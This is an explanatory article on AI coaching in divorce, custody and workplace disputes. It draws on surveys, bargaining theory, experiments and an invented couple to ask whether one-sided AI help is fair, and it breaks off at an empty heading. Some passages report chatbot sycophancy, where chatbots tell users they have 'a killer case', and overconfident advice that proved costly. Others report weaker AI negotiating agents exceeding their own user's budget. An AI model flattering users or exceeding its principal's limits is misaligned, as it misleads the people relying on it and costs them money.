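# AI Coaching in Divorce, Custody and Workplace Disputes: Is One-Sided Help Fair?

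## What is AI coaching in a personal dispute, and who uses it?

In AI coaching, an AI system prepares or advises one party to a dispute, but that person still speaks and decides. People use it in divorces, custody fights and workplace conflicts, mostly through general chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Often only one side has this help, or one side has much better help than the other. This is called asymmetric assistance, and people disagree about whether it makes a dispute more or less fair.

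Maria and Tom, an invented couple, are separating after eleven years. They have a seven-year-old daughter and a mortgaged house. Maria has a pension, and Tom has most of the debt. Every evening, after their daughter is asleep, Maria pastes Tom's latest message into a chatbot and asks what he really wants. She asks how courts in her state divide a pension, then types a furious reply and has the chatbot rework it until it sounds calm. Tom writes his messages on the train home and doesn't know about the chatbot.

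Maria and Tom are the parties to the dispute, and a settlement is an agreement that ends it. If they don't settle, a judge will decide. Maria's outside option is what she can expect from the judge, minus the fees and the months it would take to get a decision. Her reservation point is the worst settlement she would accept rather than take her outside option. Tom has a reservation point too. If he would take no less than $90,000 for his half of the house and she would pay no more than $120,000, both would prefer any price between those amounts to going to court. That range is the bargaining zone. There is no bargaining zone if his minimum is higher than her maximum.

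Maria's reservation point depends on what she believes a judge would do under the law on pensions. The assistant can change that belief, and therefore which offers she turns down.

Some settlements are also better than others for both Tom and Maria. Tom works most Saturdays and would gladly swap his weekends for two weekday evenings, while Maria would rather have the weekends. The value created by trading things the parties rank differently is called joint gains. An assistant that has only Maria's account has to guess what Tom would trade.

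A couple who cannot find such trades alone may try mediation, which is negotiation with the help of a third person who has no power to impose a result. In a survey of British divorcees by the law firm Irwin Mitchell, only 14% had resolved their divorce that way. A mediator is supposed to be neutral, while a lawyer serves one party's interests within set limits. Someone who conducts a legal case without a lawyer is called a self-represented party. *AI and the self-represented litigant* (Lenihan, 2026) links the turn to AI in family disputes to shrinking legal aid and rising costs. Maria's chatbot is neither a mediator nor a lawyer. It hears only her side, as a lawyer would, but it has no professional licence that could be taken away.

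### Adviser, coach and delegate

An assistant can help Maria in three ways, which differ in who proposes a plan first and who makes the final decision. As an adviser, it suggests a plan, such as offering Tom the two weekday evenings and asking for Christmas, and Maria accepts, edits or ignores it. As a coach, it waits for her own plan and comments before she acts. It might point out that her draft gives up a claim and asks for nothing in return. As a delegate, it writes to Tom itself and closes the deal. Only the first two count as AI coaching, because Maria still speaks and decides for herself. The same chatbot can advise in one message and coach in the next, depending on whether she types a question or pastes in a draft.

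Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) drew this distinction in *Choose Your Agent*, which reports an experiment with 243 people. Groups of three traded coloured chips over nine turns. Each player had private values for the colours and could gain only through trades that another player accepted. Everyone played three games, one with each form of help, all provided by the same language model. Players most often preferred the adviser (44%), and far fewer preferred the delegate (19%). But the group's total gains rose significantly only in the games with a delegate. The model's proposals were better than the players' own in every condition, but players with an adviser or a coach altered, overrode or ignored them and returned to the trades that people make unaided.

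A coached person's results therefore depend on both the advice and her own habits. In the chip game those habits only made the results worse, because the experimenters had fixed what every chip was worth. Nobody has fixed such values for a divorce. Maria may reject a suggestion because her daughter dreads the drive to Tom's flat, which she never mentioned to the AI. In that case, overriding the advice improves the plan.

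### What people ask for

The most direct record of real requests comes from the UK. *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs*, from the legal charity JUSTICE, draws on conversations that 77 people shared with the charity and the Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group. Participants chose which chats to share, so the collection shows the range of requests better than it shows how common each kind is.

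Direct questions about rights and procedure were the most common. Several people wanted answers without legal jargon, and one pasted in an email from their own lawyer for an explanation. Others used the chatbot to check whether their lawyer was doing a decent job. In Washingtonian's *More Couples Are Using AI to Handle Their Divorce*, divorce attorney Sanford Ain similarly describes clients who arrive already knowing the factors that decide custody, property division and alimony.

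Ain's clients also ask for a valuation, listing their savings and properties and asking what a good settlement would be. Some people share their financial records with chatbots, according to the operations director of an Ohio firm quoted in *More lawyers tackle client AI use before beginning work* (Robert, 2026). A valuation directly affects the reservation point, and a wrong one can be expensive. *AI används för att ge råd i skilsmässor* (Stenlund, 2026), a Swedish summary of a Wall Street Journal article, describes an American business owner who wanted to lower his support payments to a former partner. A chatbot told him that his chances were good, but his finances were more complicated than the chatbot's answer allowed for. It took additional lawyers and a forensic accounting review before the court began to reconsider the payments.

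Help with drafting reaches the other party most directly. Many people in the British collection asked for a version of their own text that was friendlier or had more impact, while others wanted the whole letter written for them. Jill Seiferth, a divorce lawyer interviewed by Washingtonian, sees many clients run messages through ChatGPT before sending them to an ex, and thinks this has mostly made the exchanges calmer. Judges in custody cases also read those messages as evidence of how well a parent can cooperate, which gives clients another reason to word them carefully.

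People rehearse with chatbots as well. One person asked for a script to read out on the phone after a bailiff contacted them about unpaid council tax. Another was frightened of court and wanted to know what would happen there. Some want strategy. One prompt in JUSTICE's *One in six people with a legal problem turning to AI* (2026) begins "Act as a senior UK family law solicitor and strategic divorce advisor". Hatley, who heads a family law firm, writes in *When the client brings ChatGPT to the consultation* (2026) that clients now bring finished custody proposals and asset divisions to the first meeting, often generated from a prompt one or two sentences long. An employment lawyer in Ontario told Law.com, whose story Robert relays, that she has had frank conversations with clients who wanted to bring legally invalid claims against managers or co-workers because of what an AI tool had told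 them.

In all of these uses, people also seek reassurance. In the British chats, people wrote that they felt lost and powerless, and one asked whether the chatbot agreed that they had a medical negligence claim. Such a question invites sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to agree with or validate their users more than the facts warrant. Dave Jochnowitz, a lawyer quoted in Axios' *AI legal advice is driving lawyers bananas* (2026), complains that ChatGPT tells clients they have "a killer case". Lawyers have a commercial interest in saying so, but JUSTICE, which does not sell legal services, also warns that someone who looks for comfort and legal advice in one conversation may get less reliable advice.

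### How a personal dispute differs from a sale

Much of bargaining theory starts with a buyer and a seller who meet once. If Maria were a stranger buying Tom's car, she could look up the price of similar cars, make an offer and never deal with him again. But a Wednesday evening with a child has no market price, so she has only her own sense of what it is worth and whatever she learns from a lawyer, a friend or a chatbot about what courts usually order.

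After eleven years with Tom, she also knows that he hates conflict, that he is ashamed of the debt, and roughly how long he can hold out before he signs something to end the dispute. A car buyer has to guess at such things, but Maria can type them into the assistant as background, and its advice will take them into account whether or not she meant to exploit them. Tom knows as much about her, but he isn't working through it with an assistant every evening.

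The issues are also linked, which is seldom true of the parts of a sale. *Make It Sound Like a Lawyer Wrote It* (2026), a paper of invented scenarios about AI in legal conflicts, describes a husband named Doug whose wife has a lawyer. Doug fears that if he fights too hard over money, she will seek full custody of the children. His worry about custody therefore affects what he will accept on money. He uses ChatGPT to prepare his court papers and enters the terms he wants as though the couple had already agreed on them.

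People in a dispute may have to keep dealing with each other after it ends. Maria and Tom's daughter is seven, so they face eleven more years of handovers, school meetings and sick days. *Splitting*, a report by the British company amicable, surveyed 2,000 people who had separated in the previous decade and found that 27% of couples had gone on living together after separating, for 7.3 months on average. (The company sells a cheaper alternative to divorce lawyers, but this figure does little to promote it.) An employee who files a grievance may be working under the same manager the next morning. In these situations, a victory that humiliates the other person can later do the winner more harm than good.

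The last difference, and for many people the most important, is that the daughter takes no part in the negotiation. The bargaining zone depends only on what Maria and Tom prefer, so a schedule can fall well inside it and benefit both parents while being bad for her. Better advice for one or both parents does not by itself fix this.

### How many people use it

About half of American adults now use AI chatbots, and roughly a quarter do so daily, according to the Pew Research Center (2026). The number who use them for help with a divorce is much harder to estimate.

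The figure that the Wall Street Journal reported in November 2026 comes from a survey of 133 family lawyers at one American firm, Cordell & Cordell. The firm's *Five Ways AI, Social Media and Crypto, are Dramatically Changing Family Law* (2026) presents the survey, which closed on 6 April 2026. Eighty per cent of the lawyers said they had received letters, draft court papers or suggestions on strategy from clients that they believed came from an AI tool. Most of that group saw such material only occasionally (30% of all respondents) or rarely (32%), while 13% saw it frequently and 5% very frequently. Some 59% of respondents had also received documents from the opposing side that they suspected came from AI.

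The 80% is the share of lawyers who have seen at least one example. The firm's press release, *National Law Firm Study Shows Major Shifts in Legal Space* (2026), mistakenly presents it as a share of documents. The two shares can be very different. For example, if each lawyer had thirty clients and a random 5% of clients sent in something from a chatbot, 79% of lawyers would have seen at least one case.

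A survey of lawyers can also undercount AI use, because it misses clients who don't mention their chatbot and couples who never hire a lawyer. The second group may be large. In amicable's British sample, only 28% of the couples who separated in the past year had used a lawyer. The American lawyers also relied on their own judgment to identify AI-written text. Of the 133, 84% were confident that they could spot it, but the report describes no test of whether they can. The firm, which markets itself to fathers, also has a stake in the conclusion that a chatbot is no substitute for an attorney.

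The figure is lower when the parties themselves are asked. Between December 2025 and January 2026, JUSTICE and the Administrative Fairness Lab surveyed 3,287 people in the UK, with quotas for age, gender and ethnicity. Of the 1,428 who had had a legal dispute in the previous two years, 233 (16.3%) had used a chatbot for help with it. The share was 26% among people aged 18 to 24 and 10% among those aged 55 to 64. The sample came from an online panel, which probably raises the figure, but the two-year window includes disputes from early 2024, when fewer people used chatbots. Family law was one of the subjects people raised, but the survey gives no separate figure for it and so provides no rate for divorce.

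Only 6% of the chatbot users in the survey relied on AI alone. On average they used 3.7 sources of help, compared with 1.9 for everyone else. They were less likely to have sought a solicitor's advice (33.9% against 44.6%), though the survey doesn't show whether they used a chatbot instead of a solicitor or would have gone without one anyway. They were also younger, more often male and more often in work than people who didn't use a chatbot. If the same is true in divorces, the spouse with the income is somewhat more likely to have this help.

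Other evidence is indirect. Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, searched American federal civil complaints by self-represented plaintiffs for stylistic signs of AI, and flagged 13.9% of those that did not use a standard form, after correcting for false alarms. However, federal courts do not handle ordinary divorces. In a British opinion poll reported by Today's Family Lawyer, 17% of people supported using AI for a divorce and 17% for a redundancy dispute, compared with 47% for writing a will. The poll measured attitudes, and people in a dispute may use AI even if they would not recommend it. The Law Gazette notes that members of Facebook divorce groups often tell each other to use AI instead of a lawyer.

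None of these surveys asked both sides of the same dispute, so how often the help is one-sided remains unknown. If each spouse independently had a 16.3% chance of using a chatbot, the rate in the British survey, exactly one of them would use it in 27% of divorces and both in fewer than 3%. About nine in ten divorces with any AI help would then have it on one side only. At 50% use, the one-sided share would still be two thirds. Spouses tend to resemble each other in age and habits, which lowers the one-sided share by an unknown amount. But Maria's position, in which she has an assistant and Tom neither has one nor knows about hers, is probably still the common one.

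## How does preparation change what a person gets in a settlement?

Few divorcing couples have a judge decide how to divide their money or their child's week. In *Bargaining in the Shadow of the Law*, Mnookin and Kornhauser (1979) concluded from the American estimates then available that probably fewer than 10% of divorces involved a dispute that went to court. The other couples made their own agreements, which judges usually approved quickly. In Connecticut, an uncontested hearing took four minutes on average. The law still affected those agreements, because each spouse could compare an offer with what a judge would probably order. Maria's evenings with the chatbot will therefore probably matter more in her exchanges with Tom than in a courtroom.

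### Bargaining in the shadow of the law

The law professors Mnookin and Kornhauser identified five influences on a divorce settlement. Parents differ in how much they value money and time with their child. What a court would award each parent gives that parent bargaining chips. The court's ruling is uncertain, and some people mind that more than others. A dispute also takes money and time and causes distress, and the spouse who can endure it longer has an advantage. Finally, people bluff and make threats. Mnookin and Kornhauser didn't turn these influences into a formula because they thought no theory of bargaining could confidently predict the deal a particular couple would reach.

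To see how these influences combine, suppose Maria and Tom have $400,000 in assets after debts. Both expect a judge to split it equally, and a trial would cost each of them $20,000. Maria would be left with $180,000 after a trial, so she will accept any settlement that gives her more than that. Tom would also be left with $180,000, so he will let her have up to $220,000. The bargaining zone is therefore $40,000 wide, which is the total they save by avoiding a trial.

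Maria and Tom expect the same ruling here, so the settlement zone is as wide as their combined trial costs, $40,000. If both are too optimistic about the judge, Maria expects to win more than Tom expects her to win, and the zone shrinks by the difference. If the difference is more than $40,000, there is no zone left.

The table shows how the zone shifts when only Maria's situation or beliefs change. The midpoint is the result if each side gets half the savings from settling.

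| Maria's position | Least she accepts | Most Tom concedes | Width of the zone | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She expects an equal split | $180,000 | $220,000 | $40,000 | $200,000 |
| She would also give up $10,000 to avoid the risk of a bad ruling | $170,000 | $220,000 | $50,000 | $195,000 |
| On top of that, a year's delay would cost her $10,000 | $160,000 | $220,000 | $60,000 | $190,000 |
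| She wrongly expects 40%, but has no fear of risk or delay | $140,000 | $220,000 | $80,000 | $180,000 |

The zone is wider in each of the last three rows, which makes an agreement easier to reach but worse for Maria. Suppose the equal split is only an average, and the judge is as likely to award her $160,000 as $240,000. Someone who dislikes risk will accept less than $200,000 to avoid that uncertainty. Maria will also accept less to avoid delay if she needs a deposit for a flat by the summer and Tom can wait.

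Mnookin and Kornhauser thought this especially troubling in custody cases. Courts usually decide them by "the best interests of the child", a standard so vague that rulings are hard to predict. A parent who can't bear the risk of losing the child will therefore give up more to avoid a trial, which benefits a parent who is more willing to gamble. Vague law also leaves more room for bluffing, which favours the better negotiator, and it makes people depend on an expert, who in 1979 was a lawyer, just to find out what they could claim.

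The model assumes that both spouses know roughly what the law would give them and use that knowledge. *The Elusive Shadow of the Law*, based on interviews with a small sample of recently divorced men and women, questions how far this is true. It proposes that the law's influence depends on how people frame their claims, how their lawyers take part, and whom they turn to for information. A woman who never thinks of her husband's pension as something she can claim won't bargain over it, even if the law would give her a share. A chatbot could change that by asking whether her husband has a pension.

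### From the likely ruling to a first offer

Preparation starts with learning how a judge would probably rule. Suppose a friend has told Maria that she will get only 40% of the property because Tom paid the mortgage. She then expects $160,000 from a judge, or $140,000 after costs, so an offer of $165,000 looks generous. If the chatbot correctly explains that courts in her state would probably split the property equally, she rejects that offer and holds out for at least $180,000. The judge's ruling would be the same either way, but if they settle, she gets at least $15,000 more because she knows what to expect. An incorrect answer could cost her as much. INSEAD Knowledge's *The Power of AI to Shape Negotiations* notes that chatbots have made preparation much cheaper, but that their advice can be generic or wrong.

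Knowing the likely ruling also helps a person recognise a bluff. In an example from Mnookin and Kornhauser, a couple owns $10,000 of stock, a court would certainly divide it equally, and litigation would cost each spouse $1,000. The husband threatens to sue unless his wife accepts $4,500. With proper advice, she knows that he would be left with only $4,000 after a trial, so she can refuse. Her refusal could still end in a trial if he would rather pay for one than see her get half. Legal research can't tell her whether he would, but she may have a good idea from having been married to him.

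Maria then sets her reservation point, ideally before Tom makes an offer, because his number might otherwise influence hers. After that she needs a target, the result she will aim for, because a person with only a reservation point tends to stop bargaining as soon as an offer exceeds it.

Some coaching systems reduce these steps to explicit rules. *ACE* (Shea, Kallala and colleagues, 2024) describes a coach built at Columbia University from 40 recorded negotiations between business students over used cars. It checks a buyer for eight mistakes. Two concern preparation: choosing a poor walk-away price (the reservation point) and choosing a poor target. The others are failing to make small talk, letting the seller name the first price, opening too timidly, conceding too much in a counteroffer, giving no reason for an offer, and closing badly, for example by gloating. Even these students, who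 were taking a negotiation course, set a poor target in 15 of the 40 conversations.

The rules apply to Maria if they are reversed, since a buyer wants a low number and she wants a high one. ACE puts a buyer's target in the most favourable third of the range between the lowest market price and the walk-away price. For Maria the corresponding range is the bargaining zone, and its top third runs from about $207,000 to $220,000. She chooses $210,000. (She can estimate Tom's limit because she knows roughly what a trial would cost him.)

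Tom has already offered $185,000. By ACE's rule, her reply should put the midpoint between the two offers at or beyond her target, so she should ask for at least $235,000. Tom won't agree to that, but he may move towards it, especially if she gives a reason, such as the cost of housing their daughter for most of the week. Suppose he raises his offer to $195,000. Under the rule for counteroffers, she should stay above $215,000, the halfway point between his new offer and her last one, so she asks for $216,000. He offers $204,000, and they settle at $210,000.

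Without preparation, Maria might have answered Tom's $185,000 with the $200,000 she thought fair and then split the difference at $192,500. Her preparation gets her $17,500 more, all of it from Tom's share. This assumes that he keeps bargaining. An opening demand above anything he would accept could convince him that she isn't serious, and he might then stop replying or hire a lawyer. Shea and colleagues also acknowledge that their rules reflect an American style of negotiation, and they wrote them for a sale between people who need never meet again.

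### Finding trades

The steps so far only divide $400,000. To increase the total, Maria has to work out what Tom cares about, and his demands may be misleading. Mnookin and Kornhauser note that a father may pretend to want custody to frighten a risk-averse mother into accepting less money. A coach can suggest ways to test this without accusing Tom of anything. For example, Maria could offer him two custody schedules with the same amount of money and ask which he prefers. If he shows no interest in more time with his daughter, his demand for custody was probably about the money.

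Suppose that swapping Tom's weekends for two weekday evenings is worth $10,000 to him and $12,000 to Maria. If they make the swap and divide the money equally, he has the equivalent of $210,000 and she has $212,000, a joint gain of $22,000. The bargaining zone also grows by $22,000, because Maria will now accept as little as $168,000 in cash and Tom will concede as much as $230,000. The larger zone could let them settle even if they had expected somewhat different rulings.

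The dollar values are invented, and many parents would object to putting a price on time with a child. Mnookin and Kornhauser defend the idea only within limits. They argue that a poor parent with full custody might accept slightly less time with the child in return for better housing and schooling for the child, but that no payment would make up for falling below some minimum. They add that parents find it hard to predict what they will want, because a divorce changes their lives and children grow up, and that lawyers should help clients work out their priorities. A chatbot can ask the questions a lawyer would, and *Why AI May Be Your Best Negotiation and Mediation Coach* argues that bots are especially useful for such reflection when asking a person for help would feel risky or awkward.

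Money can produce joint gains too. In Mnookin and Kornhauser's example, a husband who keeps a $10,000 car and owes his wife half its value could pay her $5,000 at once or perhaps $2,000 a year for three years. If he is short of cash and she isn't, both may prefer the instalments, though she then takes the risk that he stops paying. Instalments also give each parent some leverage over the other, since he can withhold money if she obstructs his visits, and she can make visits difficult if he doesn't pay. Courts generally reject both tactics, but parents use them because they are faster and cheaper than a lawsuit.

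Anger can do more harm than poor tactics. A spouse may fight a hopeless custody case just to punish the other one, spending the family's savings and distressing the children. If Maria sends Tom a cruel message and he responds by going to trial, together they lose $40,000 in costs, as much as the whole bargaining zone. A coach that persuades her to wait until morning before sending it may therefore help her more than one that improves her opening offer.

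### Results and confidence

The clearest experimental evidence so far on whether coaching produces such gains in practice comes from a study of ACE. Shea and colleagues recruited 374 usable participants and preregistered the study, meaning they recorded its design in advance. Everyone negotiated as a buyer against a chatbot, first over a used car and then over a summer sublet. After the car negotiation, 119 people received ACE's feedback on their mistakes, 129 received general feedback from GPT-4, and 126 received none. Nobody had help during the sublet negotiation.

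Average car prices were almost the same in the three groups. For the sublet, buyers whom ACE had coached paid $7,528, compared with $7,751 after general feedback and $7,827 after none. ACE saved them $299, or just under 4%, compared with no feedback. General feedback made no significant difference. That is discouraging for people who ask an ordinary chatbot how they did, although GPT-4 is now old, and current models may well give better feedback.

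The coached buyers got better prices, but they rated their own progress only slightly higher than the other groups did. Their average rating was 4.34, against 4.19 and 4.17, and the difference between the groups was not statistically significant (p = 0.08).

The design of the seller may account for part of the saving. Shea and colleagues had found that an ordinary chatbot gave in too easily, so theirs started with a tougher limit than its real one and relaxed it after several turns. Buyers who held out longer could expect a better price, and buyers with feedback negotiated for longer. Tom may not soften in the same way. The test also involved only one issue, so it cannot show whether ACE helps people find trades between issues. The seller was software, so no person was $299 worse off, and measuring a human opponent's loss would take an experiment with people on both sides.

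*Does AI Coaching Prepare us for Workplace Negotiations?* (Duddu, Min and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with Trucey, a coach for workplace negotiations. In it, 267 people with American work experience were randomly assigned to prepare a request for a raise, a promotion or time off with Trucey, ChatGPT or a handbook. Trucey asked 134 of them about their boss's personality, gave advice a little at a time and then played the boss in a rehearsal. Another 66 used ChatGPT, and 67 read the handbook, which had the same negotiation theory as Trucey. Everyone answered questions about their confidence and fears before and after preparing. None of them went on to negotiate, so the study has no results on raises or promotions.

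On a five-point scale, fear of negotiating fell by 0.19 with Trucey and 0.10 with the handbook, but rose by 0.14 with ChatGPT. Trucey's advantage over ChatGPT is reported as significant, but its test statistic (t = −1.8) just misses the usual 5% threshold. The difference between Trucey and the handbook was too small to be meaningful. The handbook did clearly better on psychological empowerment, which covers people's sense of competence and influence at work, with a gain of 0.26 against 0.04 for each AI system. Willingness to start a negotiation rose by about 0.3 in every group. Because everyone prepared in some way, the study can't separate the effect of preparation from that of simply thinking about the request for half an hour.

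Duddu and colleagues interviewed 15 other people and found that the handbook succeeded partly because people could read all of it and go back to any part, while the AI systems' advice was wordy and came in pieces. The interviewees did value the chance to practise an uncomfortable conversation. Someone preparing for a hearing or a meeting with a manager might therefore do best to read a good guide first and then use a chatbot to rehearse.

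The effects also varied by personality. *Not My Truce* (Duddu, Parekh and colleagues, 2026) divided the same 267 participants into three profiles. Outgoing, organised and emotionally stable people gained mostly from the handbook. Reserved people who scored low on openness gained more confidence in their abilities from Trucey than from ChatGPT. People high in neuroticism and low in agreeableness and conscientiousness gained little from any form of preparation. If that holds in a divorce, the people who find it hardest to stay calm would get the least from a coach. But the ChatGPT and handbook groups averaged only about 22 people per profile, so these patterns need testing in a larger study.

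Greater confidence can still change what a person gets. An employee too frightened to ask for a raise may never get one, and a spouse who feels sure of her position may be slower to give in. But if Maria becomes more confident without becoming better informed, she may refuse offers she should accept. Better advice doesn't help much if people ignore it, as the players in the chip-trading experiment by Zhu and colleagues often did.

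### Warm or firm

Many people ask a chatbot to make their messages friendlier, so it matters whether a friendly tone costs them money. Harang Ju of MIT designed a preregistered experiment to test this, described in an abstract that the Program on Negotiation at Harvard Law School (PON) published for a 2025 summit on AI and negotiation. Ju had people bargain in pairs while an AI system suggested chat messages to them. Some suggestions aimed only at fluent writing, others at warmth or dominance, and a comparison group had no AI. Ju expected coaching to improve both the value of the deals and people's sense of fairness, with each style working best for people receptive to it. The abstract gives no results, so the study isn't yet evidence that either warmth or dominance helps. MIT Sloan Executive Education's *AI Meets Negotiation* reports that Jared Curhan, one of the summit's chairs, concluded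 that live AI feedback can improve performance "if applied thoughtfully", but it gives no figures.

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) reports a competition in which entrants wrote instructions for AI negotiators, which then bargained with one another more than 180,000 times. The researchers had a language model score each set of instructions for warmth and dominance. Warm agents did better overall. Dominant agents claimed more of the value in a deal but had no significant advantage on other measures. Michelle Vaccaro, one of the researchers, warned in a 2026 MIT Sloan release that what works against an AI agent differs from what works against a human.

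*Communicating with Warmth in Distributive Negotiations Is Surprisingly Counterproductive*, by Jeong, Minson and colleagues, reports a field experiment and a laboratory experiment in which people bargaining over a price got better counteroffers when they worded their offers in tough, firm language than when they worded them warmly. Most people expect warmth to work better. In early figures from this research, which Jeong (2017) presented on a poster, warm buyers paid 15% more than firm ones after identical opening offers.

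The two findings may be compatible. A warm message may suggest that the writer will give way when price is the only issue, but it may help people reach a deal and reveal what they want when several issues are open. A divorce involves both kinds of bargaining. Maria can be friendly about their daughter's schedule, where she needs Tom's ideas, and still state $216,000 without apologising for it. But a chatbot asked to soften her message may also soften the number or add a line about being flexible.

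In Jeong and colleagues' laboratory experiment, people who faced firm negotiators enjoyed the exchange as much as those who faced warm ones. But unlike Maria and Tom, they didn't have a child to raise with the other person.

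## What does the other party lose when only one side has an AI assistant?

In Maria and Tom's case, which uses invented numbers, Maria's preparation got her $17,500 more than she would otherwise have settled for, all of it from Tom's share. To measure a real loss, researchers would have to run the same negotiation with and without help for one side, then compare what the unassisted person gets. Hardly anyone has done this with people on both sides. Most of the closest evidence comes from AI agents bargaining with each other, so it applies more directly to AI that negotiates for someone than to AI that coaches them.

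### One executive with AI, one without

The experiment closest to Maria's situation dates from 2024, when language models were much weaker than they are now. Yadvinder Singh Rana, a professor of cross-cultural negotiation, studied 120 senior executives who played buyers and sellers in simulated complex business deals. In each deal, neither side, one side or both had a language model, which served mainly as a coach. Executives who had it spent an hour preparing with it and could consult it once more during a three-minute break in the 35-minute talks.

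Rana summarises the results in *The Future of Negotiation*, an episode of the podcast *AI meets Negotiation Expertise*. When only the buyers had AI, they gained 48.2% more value than their counterparts. When only the sellers had it, they gained 40.6% more. When both sides had it, their joint gains were 84.4% higher than in deals without AI, and buyers' and sellers' gains differed by 2.2%.

The 48.2% is the buyer's lead over the seller, not the seller's loss. Suppose each would have got 50 points without AI. If the total stays at 100, a buyer with a 48.2% lead gets about 60 points and the seller about 40, so the seller loses almost a fifth. But if the buyer's AI also helps the pair find better trades and the total rises to 124, the seller gets 50 again. Above 124, the seller would do better than without AI, while still trailing the buyer. Rana gives no total for the one-sided deals, so we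 can tell that the unassisted executives fell well behind, but not whether they ended up worse off.

There are other reasons for caution. If the 60 pairs were spread evenly over the four arrangements, each percentage rests on about 15 deals. The executives also had two and a half hours of training in using the model for negotiation, which Maria hasn't had. And it's unclear why two-sided help worked so well. AI meets Negotiation Expertise attributes the gains to people exploring solutions in parallel while sharing less information, but a bullet-point summary of the same study on the same page lists a 28.7% increase in information sharing.

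### Agents of unequal quality

Tom might have an assistant too, but a weaker one. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a test of this among 69 of the company's employees, who each received $100 to spend in a market for used belongings. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, interviewed them about what they wanted to sell and buy. An agent then did all the trading for each person without checking back with them.

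Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs, everyone's agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's leading model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. Participants didn't know that the models differed. Only one of the all-Opus runs led to real exchanges, with 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

In the mixed runs, people with Opus closed about two more deals each than people with Haiku. Anthropic also compared the prices of 161 items that sold at least twice across the four runs. An Opus seller got $2.68 more for the same item, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. The average price was about $20, so the stronger model shifted it by 12 or 13%. In one case, a broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did. Whatever one person gained on the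 price by having the stronger agent, the other person lost, though both could still benefit from the sale.

Having a weaker AI agent can hurt a seller more than a buyer. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had AI agents bargain over cars, electronics and houses. Compared with deals in which both sides used the same strong model, sellers with a weaker agent received about 7 to 14% less, while buyers with a weaker agent paid only 1 to 2% more. The models are now old, but the experiment also showed that an agent can exceed its own buyer's budget, even without a clever opponent. GPT-3.5 and a small Qwen model did this most often, in about 6% and 12% of cases, so a person with such an agent can end up with a deal worse than their own reservation point.

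Newer models rarely agree to deals that lose money, but a stronger model doesn't always win its user a bigger share. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) analysed 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts between models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. The weakest models accepted a contract that lost money for one party in 19.2% of negotiations, while the strongest never did. More capable models also created more total value. Among OpenAI's models, the stronger one took slightly more of that value. A buyer's share fell from 37.9% to 35.2% when GPT-5-mini replaced GPT-5.2. This pattern didn't hold between companies, as Alibaba's most capable model kept only 27% of the value when it sold to other companies' models.

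The split depended most on how patient each agent was told to be, which accounted for 90% of the variation that the experiment's design produced. A spouse who can endure a long dispute has the same advantage as a patient agent, and a better chatbot may not make up for it.

### A disadvantage people didn't notice

After the trading, Anthropic showed participants their results from all four runs and asked them to rate each deal's fairness from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). Deals made by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals made by Haiku agents 4.06, both very close to the midpoint of 4. People with Opus were slightly more satisfied with their deals, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

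Participants also ranked the bundles of goods they had bought and sold in each run. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results. If all 28 had chosen by tossing a coin, a split at least that uneven would occur about a third of the time.

The fairness averages could hide some discontent, because high and low ratings cancel out. The stakes were also small. Half the items sold for $12 or less, and someone who overlooks an extra $2.45 might still notice $17,500. On the other hand, these participants could compare four versions of the same market, while Tom will see only one settlement and doesn't know that Maria would have settled for $192,500 without her chatbot. He may sincerely tell a friend that the deal seemed fair even though he lost a lot of money.

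The person who gains may not notice either. In the used-car and sublet experiment by Shea and colleagues, coached buyers paid less but rated their own progress hardly any higher. Satisfaction surveys are therefore a poor way to tell whether one-sided help has harmed anyone.

### When help takes value and when it creates it

Coaching Maria can cost Tom money, but it can also lead to trades that benefit him. Suppose that without help Maria would have settled for $192,500 of the couple's $400,000, leaving Tom $207,500. Her chatbot can help her bargain for more money. It can also suggest swapping Tom's weekends for two weekday evenings, a trade worth $12,000 to her and $10,000 to him.

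| What the coaching changes | Maria's result | Tom's result | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $192,500 | $207,500 | $400,000 |
| Her bargaining over money | $210,000 | $190,000 | $400,000 |
| The schedule | $204,500 | $217,500 | $422,000 |
| Both | $222,000 | $200,000 | $422,000 |

With both changes, the couple are $22,000 better off together, but Tom is $7,500 worse off than if Maria had never used the chatbot. He comes out ahead only if her tougher bargaining costs him less than the $10,000 he gains from the swap. If they would otherwise have gone to trial, however, Tom is better off with any settlement in the table, because a trial would have left each of them with $180,000.

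Tom's loss isn't always unfair. If Maria was about to accept a poor offer because her friend got the law wrong, and correct advice stops her, Tom loses only what he would have gained from the friend's mistake.

The chip-trading experiment by Zhu and colleagues offers some hope that help for one person can benefit the others, although all three players in each game with a delegate had access to the same AI. In those games, "unassisted" players gained 21.6% more than players in an earlier study without AI. These players chose not to use the AI for any of their own proposals, but they could still use it when answering other people's offers.

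These players may have been better at bargaining. In games with an adviser, about as many AI-assisted proposals led to trades, and those trades were almost as valuable, yet players who made their own proposals did no better than the earlier group. The 21.6% gain also falls just short of statistical significance (p = 0.054), and a correction for multiple comparisons weakens it further (p = 0.16). The same correction weakens the evidence that the groups' total gains rose with a delegate (p = 0.10). So the experiment is weak evidence that the benefits of AI help spread to people who don't use it, and it can't show what happens to someone with no access at all.

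The results also depend on how much of the advice people follow. Of the players who asked the adviser for a proposal, 29% changed it before sending, and about half of those changes made the trade smaller. Only 30.5% of players revised an offer after hearing from the coach. When deciding whether to accept someone else's offer, they kept their first decision 96% of the time, even if the coach recommended the opposite. Each turn lasted 60 seconds, and the AI took about ten seconds of that to respond. Maria has all evening to think, so she may take more of the AI's advice.

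Zhu and colleagues suggest that people chose small, even trades partly to show that they could be trusted. If Maria does the same, she might reject her assistant's advice to propose an ambitious swap that would benefit Tom, but follow its simpler advice to ask for more money. Tom would then face demands for more money because of her coaching, without getting much of its benefit.

### Does knowing the other person help?

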